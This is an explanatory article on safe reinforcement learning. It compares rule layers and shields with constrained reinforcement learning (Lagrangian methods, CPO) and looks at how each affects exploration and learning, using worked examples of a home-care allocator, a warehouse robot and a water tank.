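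This doesn't contradict the budget method, because that method requires the policy to specify before the chance event how it will split its budget. The policy could assign 1 to one situation and 0 to the other, and the shield would enforce that split.

For shields without declared budgets, Heck and colleagues offer several compromises. A *pessimistic* shield assumes the worst about everything it has no record of. It is safe, but in their experiments it allowed no more than a worst-case shield did. An *optimistic* shield assumes the best and steps in once the policy has used up the permitted risk on its actual path. It blocked only a few clearly dangerous actions, and its safety guarantee is weak. *Saturated* shields fall between these two. They commit to one set of safe policies and allow as many of them as the limit permits. They are safe and more permissive than pessimistic shields, but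 building a good one can require a very large number of recorded histories.

### When nobody knows the probabilities

Probabilistic shields need probabilities, which an organisation usually has to estimate from limited records. Suppose the agency would let assistants treat small wounds alone if the chance of a serious complication were below 5%. Assistants have treated 20 such wounds without a complication. The simple estimate of the risk is zero, and a shield based on it would allow the visits. But 20 good outcomes are weak evidence. The Clopper–Pearson method, a standard way to compute a confidence interval for a proportion, gives a 95% interval from 0 to about 17%. After 200 wounds without a complication, the upper end would be about 1.8%.

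*Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues, 2026) builds shields from intervals of this kind. The method computes an interval for every uncertain probability and assumes the worst values inside the intervals. The intervals contain the true probabilities with a chosen level of confidence, such as 95%, and if they do, the risk of a violation stays below the limit. The method has to divide the permitted chance of error among all the intervals, so each is wider than it would be on its own.

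In tests on three simulated tasks, the robust shields met the safety limit. Shields based on simple estimates often broke it when the researchers had drawn a small or moderate number of samples. The robust shields also reduced reward at small sample sizes. In one version of Pac-Man with unreliable movement, the smallest samples left so much uncertainty that the researchers could not construct a robust shield.

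A robust shield may also prevent the system from collecting the data needed to relax it. The agency can't get from 20 treated wounds to 200 while the shield forbids assistants to treat them. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues drew their samples from a simulator, but the agency doesn't have one.

Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, address this by recomputing the shield as the policy gathers experience. They assume that the designers know which outcomes are possible but not how likely they are. In their example, an action's risk is between 10% and 30%, and the limit is 20%. A robust shield uses the upper figure and blocks the action. An optimistic shield uses the lower figure and allows it, which produces the missing data but may expose someone to a risk above the limit. Accepting that risk to get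 the data is reasonable for a simulated robot. In wound care, the decision resembles approving a clinical trial, and the clinical lead should make it openly instead of leaving it to a software setting.

Shperberg and colleagues go further and use no model. Their system keeps a table of state–action pairs that have proved catastrophic and forbids them for every agent that shares the table. It cannot prevent the first mistake of each kind. It also relies on someone identifying the action that made the catastrophe unavoidable, a task Shperberg and colleagues compare to the work of air-accident investigators.

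### What the guarantee depends on

Krasowski and colleagues prove the basic guarantee that if a system starts in a state where at least one action is verifiably safe, there is a sequence of safe actions that keeps it safe until the end of the task. An action counts as safe only if every state it can lead to is acceptable and itself offers a safe action, so a system that takes only safe actions never runs out of them.

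This requires a safe starting state. If the agency begins the day with one nurse visit available and three rounds that may each bring an urgent case, it is outside the winning region, and no shield can guarantee a nurse for every urgent patient.

The layer must also always leave the policy at least one allowed action. In theory, starting in a safe state guarantees this. In practice, the guarantee can fail when different people write the rules, or when the shield tolerates some risk and an unlucky outcome leads to a state where every action exceeds the risk threshold. When no action is allowed, Pranger and Könighofer's software falls back on the least risky ones, which keeps the system running but drops the original limit.

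The model must also cover everything that can happen. It can safely include things that never happen, but the shield then blocks more actions than necessary. If a plumber adds a second pipe to the water tank and the inflow rises to 3 litres per second, opening the valve at 93 litres can bring the level to 102, even though the shield works as designed. The stock condition likewise works only if there is at most one urgent case per round.

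In the safety game that Alshiekh and colleagues use to construct a shield, the system wins automatically if the environment does something the model ruled out. This makes mathematical sense, because a shield can't guarantee safety for events outside its model. But after such an event, the shield allows every action. An operator should therefore treat any departure from the model as an alarm and have a separate fallback ready.

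Finally, the layer needs correct facts about the situation. As Könighofer and colleagues point out, a shield can keep a system out of every state labelled "collision", but it can't make a camera recognise an obstacle. In Pranger and Könighofer's library, the user has to write the function that translates raw observations into the model's states, and a mistake in it makes the shield's checks unreliable.

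Designers can allow for small sensor errors by adding a margin. If the tank's sensor can be off by 1 litre either way, the limits of 93 and 4 become 92 and 5. For less predictable errors, *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Logic Shields* (2023) proposes a shield that takes noisy sensor readings and adjusts the policy's choices according to how likely each action is to be safe. This is more realistic than a yes-or-no decision from an unreliable reading, but it makes unsafe choices less likely without ruling them out.

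A plain rule such as the wound rule needs fewer of these conditions. It makes no prediction, so it needs no model or safe starting state, only a correct record of the wound and at least one clinician or hospital able to take the patient. Its guarantee is narrower, though, because it can stop an assistant from treating the wound alone today but can't keep a nurse free for tomorrow.

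## How does this differ from constrained reinforcement learning?

A rule layer can sit above a policy that was trained without the rules. *Constrained reinforcement learning* changes the training itself. The designers set a limit on some unwanted quantity, such as wear or the number of accidents, and the policy learns to maximise reward while keeping the average within that limit. Once training ends, nothing checks individual actions unless someone adds a separate filter.

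### The constrained Markov decision process

Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs*, trace the *constrained Markov decision process* to work by Eitan Altman in 1999. It adds a cost function c(s, a) and a limit d to an ordinary Markov decision process. The task is then to

maximise E_π[Σ_t γ^t · r(s_t, a_t)], subject to E_π[Σ_t γ^t · c(s_t, a_t)] ≤ d

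Here E_π is the average over everything that could happen under the policy π, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that reduces the weight of later rewards and costs. A problem can have several costs, each with its own limit.

Because the limit applies to the average cost across runs, a policy may exceed it on one run if its cost is low enough on others. If the cost is 1 when a robot falls and 0 otherwise, and a fall ends the run, the limit is roughly a cap on the probability of a fall.

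In theory, this framework can also express a ban. Costs are never negative, so an average cost of zero means that the costly action never happens. A limit of zero on assistants treating open wounds on their own would be equivalent to the wound rule. But training only approximates the solution, so the ban would hold only as well as the policy had learned it.

### A fast action and a slow one

An invented example shows what it means to limit an average. A warehouse robot can make each trip fast or slowly. A fast trip earns 10 and causes 1 unit of wear, while a slow trip earns 4 and causes none. Average wear may not exceed 0.3 per trip. If the robot goes fast with probability p, then

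average reward = 10p + 4(1 − p) = 4 + 6p

average wear = p

The best choice is p = 0.3, which earns 5.8. A policy that did the same thing on every trip would either break the limit or earn only 4, so the best policy chooses at random.

A rule that bans fast trips also earns 4 per trip, 1.8 less than the limit would have allowed. If a fixed penalty instead deducts w points for each unit of wear, a fast trip scores 10 − w and a slow one scores 4. The robot always goes fast when w is below 6 and always goes slowly when w is above 6. At exactly 6, every value of p gives the same score, so the penalty doesn't favour 0.3.

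Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Constrained Policy Optimization*, found a similar jump when they trained a simulated four-legged robot to run in a circle without leaving a safe area. With a penalty of 1 for leaving, the robot earned high rewards but spent a great deal of time outside the area. With a penalty of 5, it stayed inside but never learned to earn any reward.

A rule layer can do better with a *quota rule* than with a ban. Suppose the layer counts fast trips and blocks the fast action after the third one in each set of ten trips. A robot that goes fast whenever the rule allows it then earns 5.8, the same as the best random policy.

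| Method | Share of fast trips | Average reward | Tens with more than three fast trips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on fast trips | 0% | 4 | None |
| Fixed penalty below 6 | 100% | 10 | All |
| Fixed penalty above 6 | 0% | 4 | None |
| Best random policy under the limit | 30% | 5.8 | About 35% |
| Quota of three in every ten | 30% | 5.8 | None |

With the random policy, about one in twenty blocks of ten trips contains six or more fast trips. The quota prevents this within each block, but three fast trips at the end of one block and three at the start of the next would still make six in a row. A quota worded to cover any ten consecutive trips would prevent that too.

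### The Lagrangian method, step by step

The *Lagrangian method* adjusts the penalty during training, so designers don't have to guess it. It combines the reward, the cost and the limit into one quantity:

L(π, λ) = J_r(π) − λ · (J_c(π) − d)

J_r and J_c are the policy's expected reward and expected cost, and λ is the penalty, known as the *Lagrange multiplier*. Training repeats a short loop:

1. Start with a multiplier, usually λ = 0.
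2. Improve the policy using the reward r − λc, with λ held fixed.
3. Run the policy and measure its average cost.
4. Replace λ with λ + α · (measured cost − d), or with 0 if the result is negative, and return to step 2. The number α sets the size of the adjustment.

The multiplier rises while the policy is over the limit and falls while it is under. *Comfort as a Constraint or as a Cost in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a paper on heating and cooling buildings, notes that the multiplier has a similar effect to a fixed penalty, but an algorithm adjusts it. Kushwaha and colleagues interpret the multiplier as the price of violating the constraint. For the warehouse robot, the multiplier is 6, because each extra unit of permitted wear allows 6 more points of reward. Raising the limit from 0.3 to 0.4 would therefore earn another 0.6 points per trip.

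Ramirez and colleagues compared the Lagrangian method with fixed penalties on a small classification task, in which the average predicted probability of one class had to be at least 70%. None of the fixed penalties they tried reached the target exactly, but the Lagrangian method did so with adjustment sizes that differed by orders of magnitude. The researchers concede that a model that meets a limit on its training data may still break it on new data.

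Finding the right λ does not always produce the right policy. Suppose α = 1, and in each round the warehouse robot adopts the best policy for the current λ, going slowly if there is a tie. At first it always goes fast, which exceeds the limit by 0.7, so λ rises by 0.7 per round and reaches 6.3 after nine rounds. The robot then always goes slowly, and λ falls by 0.3 per round until it drops below 6 and the robot speeds up again. From then on, the robot goes fast in three rounds out of every ten. That average is exactly right, but no single round has the right policy. Engineers who stopped the training would be left with a robot that always went fast or always went slowly.

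*State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) shows that this is a real limitation of the method. In its example, a robot must spend at least a third of its time in each of two regions and as much of the remaining time as possible in a place between them. No fixed weighting of these goals produces a policy that meets the requirements, and Lagrangian training is not guaranteed to settle on such a policy either. The paper's solution is to train a policy that takes λ as an input, and to keep updating λ after deployment. It proves that the long-run averages then meet every requirement, with a reward close to the best possible.

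If the warehouse robot updated λ after each trip, it would eventually make three fast trips in every ten without choosing at random. But Calvo-Fullana and colleagues start λ at zero in deployment, so the robot's first nine trips would all be fast. A guarantee about the long-run average permits this, while a quota would allow only the first three.

Most learned policies change gradually, so their costs swing around the limit instead of jumping. Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, explain the swings in terms of control engineering. The standard update adds up past errors, so the penalty keeps growing while the policy exceeds the limit and is often too high by the time the cost comes down. Their PID method added a term for the current error and another for how fast the cost is changing, which damped the swings. *Enhance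 the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) uses a more elaborate controller that also estimates and corrects for disturbances.

### Constrained policy optimisation and its successors

With the Lagrangian method, policies may break the limit while the multiplier is still adjusting. Achiam and colleagues designed *constrained policy optimisation* (CPO) to keep every policy during training close to meeting it. CPO uses experience from the current policy to estimate how a small change would affect reward and cost. It picks the change with the highest estimated reward that keeps the estimated cost within the limit. The new policy must also stay inside a *trust region*, a set of policies similar to the current one, because the estimates are unreliable further away. If no policy in the region meets the limit, CPO ignores reward and reduces the cost.

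Achiam and colleagues prove that the expected cost after an exact update is at most

d + √(2δ) · γ · ε / (1 − γ)²

where δ is the size of the trust region. The number ε measures how far the new policy's choice of action would shift the old policy's expected cost, in the state where this shift is largest. The guarantee is weak in practice. With δ = 0.01 and γ = 0.99, the permitted excess is about 1,400 times ε.

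The experiments are more persuasive than the bound. Achiam and colleagues tested CPO on a simulated point, four-legged robot and humanoid. CPO kept constraint values close to the limit, while a Lagrangian method often overshot or undershot it during training.

Later results were more mixed. In *GUARD* (2023), a benchmark for safe reinforcement learning, Lagrangian methods generally had the best safety results. CPO-type methods kept rewards high but were less safe, especially on robots with many moving parts. *Embedding Safety into RL* (2024) reports that CPO tends to oscillate around the cost limit and exceed it, because the cost estimates are noisy and the limit affects updates only when the policy is already close to it. Its method builds each trust region only from policies that meet the limit.

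*Projection-Based Constrained Policy Optimization* (2020) describes a method that first updates the policy to increase reward, then moves it to the nearest policy that meets the limit. The second step resembles projection in a rule layer, but it adjusts the whole policy instead of a single action.

### When an average is enough

For quantities that add up, such as wear, energy use or spending, an average is often the right thing to limit. Suppose speed helps the warehouse robot only with urgent loads. Half of all sets of ten trips contain five urgent loads, and the other half contain one. Under an average limit, the robot can go fast for every urgent load, making six fast trips in twenty and earning 5.8 per trip. The quota prevents it from going fast for two of the urgent loads in each busy set, so it earns only 5.2 per trip. The quota is stricter than the warehouse needs, since motor wear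 depends on the total number of fast trips, however they are grouped.

Other requirements have to hold every time. Kushwaha and colleagues give the examples of force limits on robot arms and dose limits in medicine. A low dose for one patient does not make up for an overdose given to another. The wound rule also has to hold every time. An average limit would let the agency send an assistant to one patient because it had sent nurses to all the others.

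*Learning When to Act* (2026) shows how far an average-based method can fall short of such a requirement. It tested a policy that decided how long a controller could wait before its next update. In one version, a safety check overrode the policy whenever it predicted a violation. Another version used Lagrangian training, so a predicted violation only led to a penalty. Even the best saved versions of the Lagrangian policy had violation rates of 8% on a pendulum and 35% on a simulated drone. The version with the override had no violations, but only because the override blocks exactly the events that the test counts. The waiting times are more informative. The goal was to wait longer, and the override also let the controller do that on average, with 0.385 seconds against 0.304 for the pendulum.

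It is also hard to train a policy to meet a very small cost limit. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues compared their probabilistic shield with CPO and a Lagrangian method, and raised the cost limit to 0.5 because the two constrained methods seemed to perform poorly with smaller ones. Even so, neither converged within a million steps on four of the tasks. CPO converged on two others, but much more slowly than the shielded policy. The comparison favours the shield, which had the safety-relevant probabilities from the start, and the results average only three runs per method. Still, they suggest that setting the limit to zero is a poor way to train a policy to obey a ban.

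A filter can also enforce an average limit, so the division between average limits and per-decision rules is not strict. *ProSh* (2025) keeps the expected cost within a limit with a risk budget, much as Hamel-De le Court and colleagues do. *From Cumulative Constraints to Adaptive Runtime Safety Control for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tracks the cost so far and converts the remaining budget into a limit on the next action. This limit is loose at first and tightens as the policy uses up its budget. The filter's check depends on the accuracy of its cost estimates.

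### Changing the limit, and knowing enough to set one

Suppose the warehouse lowers the wear limit to 0.2. With a quota, someone changes "three" to "two", and the robot earns 5.2 starting with the next ten trips. A policy trained for a limit of 0.3 has the old mix of fast and slow trips in its weights, so it needs more training.

Researchers have been trying to reduce this disadvantage. Bai, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Sequence Modeling for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, note that most methods that learn from fixed records produce a policy tied to one limit. Their policy takes the permitted cost as an input, so an operator can ask for a different limit without retraining. Such requests can fail when the records contain few examples of high reward at low cost, so Bai and colleagues give those examples more weight in training.

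Changing what counts as a cost, for instance when an obstacle moves, is harder still. Girstl, Mattick and Mutschler (2026), in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Representations*, separate the costs from the rest of what the network has learned, so that engineers can update one matrix instead of the whole network. This makes retraining quicker, but it is still needed.

Constrained reinforcement learning has the advantage when nobody can describe the danger in advance. Krasowski and colleagues point out that, unlike a shield, it needs no model of the environment, because the policy learns about harmful events from experience. But those events have to happen, at least in a simulator, for the policy to learn from them.

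If the organisation already knows which actions it forbids, learning this from experience is wasteful. *Confessions of a Masked MDP* (2026) argues against folding a fixed fact, whether an action is permitted, into a reward that varies by chance. The learner then needs many noisy samples to discover what a single check could have established. By this argument, the agency should never make its allocator learn the wound rule from penalties.

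### Obligations and prohibitions inside the training

Makarova and Abbas (2025), in *Deontically Constrained Policy Improvement in Reinforcement Learning Agents*, keep the rules separate from the reward but apply them while the algorithm is building the policy. They write the rules in *deontic logic*, a formal language for obligations, permissions and prohibitions. In one example, a home-care robot is rewarded for finishing its tasks quickly, while the rules require medication to follow breakfast except on fasting days and allow the person to linger over coffee.

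The algorithm handles requirements such as "with probability at least 0.85, reach the goal without first entering a hazard". It starts with a policy that meets the requirement, then goes through the states one at a time. For each action in a state, it calculates the probability of meeting the requirement if the robot takes that action and then follows its current policy. It discards actions whose probability is below the threshold, then switches to the highest-valued remaining action if that would improve the policy. It stops when no switch would improve the policy.

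Makarova and Abbas prove that the final policy meets the requirement and that no single permitted switch would improve it. A better policy may still exist, but reaching it would take several switches at once. They tested the algorithm on two problems, with four and six states. It found the best policy for the smaller problem but stopped at a worse one for the larger. Adding random switches helped, but for the hazard requirement, even the best setting reached the best policy in only 42 of 100 trials.

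The tests did not include the household norms. The algorithm also needs to know the exact transition probabilities. The rules remain readable, as in a rule layer, but adding a rule requires running the algorithm again. Nothing checks the robot's actions afterwards, so an error in the probabilities could lead the robot to take a forbidden action.

de la Chica Rodriguez and Vera Díaz (2026), in *Selection as Power*, apply outside limits to the learned parameters. Their system learns which of several AI agents should handle each task in simulated financial settings. After every learning step, it moves the parameters back inside a region that the learner cannot alter, which caps how often it can select any one agent. Without the cap, the system repeatedly ended up choosing the same agent every time. With the cap, it kept learning and still spread the work. The tests assumed a perfect judge of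 every answer, which a bank would not have.

### Using both

*From Cumulative Constraints to Adaptive Runtime Safety Control for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* treats constrained training and filtering as complementary. The training makes the policy propose fewer forbidden actions, and the filter blocks those it still proposes.

A rule layer and constrained reinforcement learning can be combined by giving each requirement to the method that suits it. *Chance-Constrained Inspection Viewpoint Sequencing for On-Orbit Servicing via Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) does this for a spacecraft that inspects another from a series of viewpoints. The system can calculate the fuel for each planned move, so a mask removes any viewpoint that would take too much fuel to reach. Whether the spacecraft strays too close to its target depends partly on chance, because its engines don't execute a plan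 perfectly, so a Lagrange multiplier keeps down the average rate of these close approaches during training.

A system can also apply both methods to the same requirement, using constrained reinforcement learning during training and a rule layer after deployment. *Lagrangian or Lyapunov?* (2026) trains a policy that connects mobile users to base stations, with limits on energy use and on how often a user switches station. During training, multipliers penalise violations. After deployment, a mask tracks what is left of each allowance and blocks any action that would exceed it. The mask is off during training so that the policy can learn from its violations. *Learned Lyapunov Shielding for Adaptive Control* (2026) also uses a penalty during training and projection after deployment.

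Adding a filter to a policy that was trained to meet a limit on average can leave part of that limit unused. Suppose the warehouse applies its quota to the random policy that goes fast 30% of the time. In some sets of ten trips, the policy chooses a fourth fast trip and the quota blocks it. In others, it makes only one or two fast trips and leaves the rest of the quota unused. The robot therefore averages about 2.4 fast trips in ten and earns 5.46 per trip instead of 5.8.

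The policy could use the full quota if it knew how many fast trips were left. In *Sauté RL*, Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues (2022) add the remaining budget to the state and give the policy a large penalty during training whenever the budget falls below zero. They aim to meet the limit on every run, since it isn't enough for a plane to land safely 99% of the time. In practice the penalty has to be finite, so the method only approximates this aim, and a quota in the rule layer would still be useful as a backstop. They also found that training with random starting budgets can produce one policy for a range of limits, so the warehouse could change its quota from three to two without retraining the robot.

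## Does a rule layer make learning by trial and error safe?

A rule layer can stop a learner from taking any forbidden action if the layer has the right information and runs from the start of training. The actions it allows can still cause harm, and the layer changes what the policy learns.

### Why exploration is the hard case

Without rules, a learner finds out that an action is bad by taking it. It must also keep trying actions that look worse than the best one found so far, because some may turn out better. A common scheme picks an action at random a small share of the time and otherwise takes the one with the highest estimated value. Brorholt and colleagues set that share at 5%.

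If the home-care allocator explores this way without a rule layer, about 50 of every 1,000 patients with open wounds get a random choice among the four options. About 25 of those 50 get a phone call or an assistant visit, both of which the wound rule forbids. This happens even if the allocator has learned the rule perfectly, because a random choice doesn't depend on what it has learned.

Pranger and Könighofer saw violations continue in the same way in a small simulated world where an agent crosses slippery tiles next to lava. Across five training runs, the agent without a shield learned to earn a reasonable reward but kept falling into the lava until the end of training. Agents behind shields with risk thresholds of 1% and 0.1% earned high rewards early and fell in only a few times. In a second world, with a patrolling opponent, the agent without a shield never learned to avoid capture.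 These conditions favoured shields because the software generated an exact model of each world.

With a mask, all 50 of the allocator's random choices are nurse visits or hospital referrals. None of them breaks the wound rule, but about 25 patients go to hospital so that the allocator can learn, compared with 12 or 13 without the mask. The rules determine which experiments the allocator may run, but the agency still has to decide whether those experiments are acceptable.

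### Adding the layer during training or afterwards

A team can train the policy without the rule layer and add the layer at deployment. This is reasonable if training takes place in a simulator, where violations hurt nobody. However, the policy will have learned to rely on actions that the layer then blocks.

Suppose a patient has a blister that will open overnight. The allocator can send a nurse today, for a total value of 7, phone today and send an assistant tomorrow, for 9, or phone today and send a nurse tomorrow, for 5. An allocator trained without the wound rule learns that phoning today is worth 9, so it phones. The next day the wound is open and the layer blocks the assistant, so the allocator sends a nurse. The patient gets the worst of the three plans, even though every decision obeyed the rule.

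Training with the layer on avoids this. In Q-learning, a method that learns action values from experience, the learner moves its estimate of Q(s, a) towards the reward plus the best value available in the next state. Krasowski and colleagues describe the version for masking, which considers only allowed actions in the next state:

target for Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ · max Q(s′, b), over all actions b with φ(s′, b) = 1

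Tomorrow's assistant visit no longer counts, so the value of phoning falls to 5 and the allocator sends a nurse today.

*Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) proves that a policy whose every action passes through a safety filter during training performs as well, in the long run, as one trained to take the constraints into account. This holds even if the policy has no information about the filter. Many researchers have assumed instead that hard constraints during training limit how good the final policy can become. The proof compares only policies that meet the same constraints, so it does not rule out worse performance when the constraints are too strict.

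Alshiekh and colleagues reach a related result by treating the shield and the environment as a single Markov decision process, so any algorithm that converges on ordinary Markov decision processes also converges on this one. This requires that the learner can observe the shield's state and that any method of picking substitute actions stays the same over time. When the water tank holds 50 litres, for example, a command to close the valve works if the valve has been open for three seconds, but otherwise the shield overrides it. A learner that observed only the water level would see the same action produce different results for no apparent reason. The wound rule depends only on the patient's current state, so the allocator needs no extra information.

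### Effects on learning speed

In most of the published experiments, the policy learned faster with a rule layer because the layer kept it from spending time on forbidden actions.

*A Closer Look at Invalid Action Masking in Policy Gradient Algorithms* (Huang and Ontañón, 2020) compares masking invalid commands with penalising them in a simple strategy game. The agent scores a point when a worker harvests a resource and another when the worker brings it back to base. Each command must name a square containing a unit that the agent can control, and there are usually only two such squares. A random guess finds one 12.5% of the time on the smallest map and 0.35% on the largest. Huang and Ontañón tried four penalties for invalid commands (0, 0.01, 0.1 and 1), with four training runs per setting. They also tested the agents trained with a mask after switching the mask off.

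| Map size | Average score with a mask | With the best penalty | With the mask removed after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 × 4 | 40.00 | 40.00 | 33.53 |
| 10 × 10 | 40.00 | 0.50 | 25.93 |
| 16 × 16 | 40.00 | 1.00 | 17.32 |
| 24 × 24 | 40.00 | 0.50 | 17.37 |

Agents with a mask reached 40 points on every map, after 9% to 18% of the training time. On the three larger maps, agents trained with penalties hardly scored. On the smallest map, the agent trained with a penalty of 1 learned to stop giving invalid commands, but it also stopped harvesting and scored nothing.

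The game discarded invalid commands without further harm, so the experiment measured how quickly agents learned and had little to do with safety. The gap is also unusually large because almost every possible command was invalid. The wound rule forbids two of four options, so a mask would save the allocator much less time.

Alshiekh and colleagues tested shields in four settings. In two grid worlds, where a robot had to visit coloured regions in order, only the unshielded robots earned negative rewards, and the shielded ones tended to learn faster. In a driving simulation, the shielded car never crashed and learned faster, while the unshielded car was still crashing at the end. In a water tank task, both kinds of learner found the best policy, but the shielded ones did so much sooner. In the Atari game *Seaquest*, the shield prevented violations of two rules about when a submarine may surface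 and did not affect the score.

If an organisation has enough records, it can train a policy on them without new experiments. *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that shields helped here too when data was scarce, both on average and in the worst cases. With large datasets, methods with and without shields performed about equally well.

### Which action gets the credit?

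When the rule layer replaces an action, the environment responds to the replacement rather than to the action the learner proposed. The designers have to decide which of the two actions the learner should associate with the result.

Suppose the allocator proposes sending an assistant to treat an open wound, the rule layer sends a nurse instead, and the nurse's visit turns out to be worth 7. Krasowski and colleagues distinguish four ways to record this. The table applies them to the example, with an invented penalty of 2.

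| What the learner records | What it learns |
|---|---|
| The proposed action and the reward | An assistant visit is worth 7 |
| The proposed action and the reward minus a penalty | An assistant visit is worth 5 |
| The executed action and the reward | A nurse visit is worth 7 |
| The executed action with the reward, and the proposed action with the penalty | A nurse visit is worth 7 and an assistant visit is worth 5 |

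Crediting the proposed action does not teach the allocator to stop proposing assistants, since this seems to work as well as proposing a nurse. This does no harm while the layer is on. Crediting the executed action gives an accurate value for nurse visits, but the value of an assistant visit never changes. If it started at 8, the allocator will keep proposing assistants indefinitely. Subtracting a penalty from the proposed action's reward teaches the allocator to propose a nurse itself.

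The substitute also affects what the allocator learns. If the layer replaces a proposal to send an assistant with a random choice between a nurse visit, worth 7, and a hospital referral, worth 3, the proposal earns 5 on average. The allocator then learns to prefer nurse visits even without a penalty.

Which action to record also depends on the learning algorithm. An *on-policy* algorithm learns only from experience the current policy has just produced, while an *off-policy* algorithm can also learn from older experience or from someone else's choices. *Safety Filtering While Training* (2024) explains that on-policy algorithms must therefore record the proposed action. Off-policy algorithms can record the executed action, and so treat the filter as an expert to imitate.

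Krasowski and colleagues compared these options on a simulated pendulum and a simulated drone, using five learning algorithms and ten training runs for each combination. Policies without a safety layer violated the safety requirement during training, even after their performance had levelled off. There were no violations with replacement, projection or masking.

On the drone, the harder of the two tasks, replacement with a random safe action earned more reward on average than projection or masking, and it intervened less often. Recording the proposed action with a penalty gave the best results for both replacement and projection, beating the average for policies trained with no safety layer. Recording the executed action helped projection but hurt replacement, probably because replacement changes actions more, so the executed action is one the policy would rarely have chosen.

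The damage was clearest with PPO, a widely used on-policy algorithm. In pendulum tests after training, one version of PPO with projection averaged a reward of −0.52 (closer to zero is better) when it had learned from executed actions, and the filter changed 28% of its actions. When it had learned from proposed actions with a penalty, the average reward was −0.14 and the filter changed none of its actions.

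Still, a penalty isn't always best. In the larger of Alshiekh and colleagues' grid worlds, the only learner to find the shortest route had no penalty and submitted a ranked list of three actions at each step. Learners with a penalty learned a longer route. Krasowski and colleagues also warn that on other tasks a penalty may need careful tuning or fail. Their ranking of the three mechanisms is tentative because it comes from two tasks about keeping a system stable.

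Masking a list of discrete options avoids most of this problem, because the agent always executes the action it proposes. But an implementation can still calculate the learning update incorrectly. Huang and Ontañón tested a version that chose actions from the masked probabilities but calculated the update from the unmasked ones. It scored as well as correct masking or better on three of the four maps, but its policy changed much more abruptly between updates. On the largest map it needed 49% of the training time to solve the task, compared with 18% for correct masking. This kind of bug is easy to miss, because the agent obeys the mask and eventually performs well.

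### Removing or changing the layer

A policy trained behind a rule layer may depend on it. In Huang and Ontañón's tests, removing the mask cut the score by 16% on the smallest map and by more than half on the two largest. The agents then gave between 64 and 165 commands per game to squares with no valid unit, in games of at most 200 steps. On the three larger maps, they still did far better than agents trained with penalties, so they had learned something useful about the task, but not which commands were invalid.

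The mathematics explains why. Suppose a policy has four actions with equal scores, the third is forbidden, and the agent takes the first and earns a reward of 1. Without a mask, the update changes the four scores in proportion to

(0.75, −0.25, −0.25, −0.25)

With a mask, the remaining actions each have probability 1/3, and the update is

(0.67, −0.33, 0, −0.33)

Training never directly updates the forbidden action's score, however long it lasts. If someone removes the mask, the action's probability depends on its starting score and on side effects of other changes to the network.

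Alshiekh and colleagues point out that a policy trained with a shield that replaces unsafe actions may still choose them, whether the learner gets a penalty or the ordinary reward for a blocked action, so the shield has to stay on after training. *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026), a paper on competing robots, deliberately pairs each policy with the same filter in training and deployment. The policy learns tactics that avoid unnecessary overrides, which leaves less for an opponent to exploit.

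An organisation that trains this way should therefore treat the policy and its rule layer as one product. That product needs a safe fallback in case the layer fails, because the policy may never have learned to act safely without the layer.

Rule changes raise a similar issue. If the clinical lead amends the wound rule to allow trained assistants, an allocator trained behind the old rule has no data on such visits. Its estimate of their value is a guess, perhaps based on assistants' visits to patients with closed wounds, so it may send assistants too often or not at all. Tightening a rule is safer because it removes the forbidden option, but values that depended on that option being available later are now too high, as with the blister. Regular retraining, which some cooling plants do daily, can correct both errors over time.

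### When rules hide a better policy

A layer that forbids too much can prevent the policy from finding good solutions. Krasowski and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that stays parked at the roadside forever because its safety check allows nothing else. They also note that a policy trained without a layer may learn more, because its training includes the results of unsafe actions.

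Liu (2026), in *Auditability Is Not One Property*, shows that a rule layer can make performance much worse when the rules come from the learner's own past actions. The task was to balance a pole on a moving cart for up to 500 steps. Every 50 attempts, software looked for situations in which the agent had taken the same action at least 70% of the time, and turned each one into a rule that forced that action from then on. Over eight training runs, the average score was 271.6 with the rules and 327.0 without them. Three runs improved, one of them from 154 to 500. The other five got worse, and one fell from 500 to 96.

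Liu identifies two mechanisms that could have caused the damage. First, when the rules leave only one action, its probability is 1 whatever the policy's scores are, so the agent learns nothing from that step. This happened in 37% to 74% of training steps, depending on the run. Second, the rules affected the evidence used to create them. On average, 68% of the observations behind the final set of rules came from steps where a rule had forced the action, and the software never withdrew a rule.

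Liu then tested the trained networks with the rules switched off. They averaged 225.1, so the agents had mostly come to depend on the rules. But the network from the worst run scored 486 on its own, against 96 with the rules overriding it, so in that run the network had learned a good policy that the rules kept it from following.

These rules recorded early habits, and nobody had judged whether they were sensible, so the results are weak evidence about rules that experts write for good reasons. But self-confirming evidence is a more general problem. As long as the wound rule blocks assistants, the agency collects no records that could show whether it still needs the rule.

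### Learning the rules as well

Another objection is that a shield requires the knowledge that learning was supposed to supply, and that engineers who already have a model of the environment could calculate the best policy directly.

Alshiekh and colleagues accept that the main downside of their method is that it needs a model, but argue that this is unavoidable. If the set of safe actions depends on the situation, someone has to know something about the situation to identify them. They also show that a little knowledge can be enough. The shield for their driving simulation took two seconds to compute and used only information about which side of the car was within 60 pixels of a wall. The policy still had to learn to steer around the block. This is a good answer when people understand the danger better than the task, as with open wounds, but it doesn't help when nobody knows what the dangers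 are.

In that case, a system can try to learn the shield from experience, as Shperberg and colleagues do with their table of catastrophic mistakes. In a simple simulated environment, their method made fewer catastrophic mistakes and earned more reward than ordinary PPO and several methods designed for safe learning. The advantage was greatest when several agents shared the table.

If the system identifies mistakes correctly, the table guarantees only that no agent repeats a recorded mistake and that no safe action is blocked. But it treats each combination of facts as a new situation. If the agency recorded three wound sizes, four locations and five age groups, the table would have 60 separate entries for open wounds, and filling them could take 60 harmful visits. A clinician could write one rule to cover them all. The table is useless in continuous environments, where exactly the same situation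 almost never recurs.

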